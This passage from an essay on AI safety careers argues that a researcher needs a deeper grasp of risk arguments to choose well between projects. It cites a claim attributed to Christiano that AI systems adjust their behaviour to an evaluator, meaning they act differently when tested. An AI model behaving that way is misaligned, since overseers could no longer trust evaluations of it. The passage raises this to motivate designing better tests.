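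How much of the argument a person needs to grasp depends on her job. An accountant at a safety organisation can rely on her colleagues for nearly everything once she has decided the problem is worth working on, but a researcher has to keep choosing what to do next, often on questions nobody has answered. Suppose the researcher can either help models score better on existing safety tests or design tests that models are less likely to recognise. The two projects will seem equally worthwhile to her if she knows only that AI is dangerous, whereas understanding Christiano's point that systems adjust their behaviour to an evaluator gives her a reason to design the new tests.
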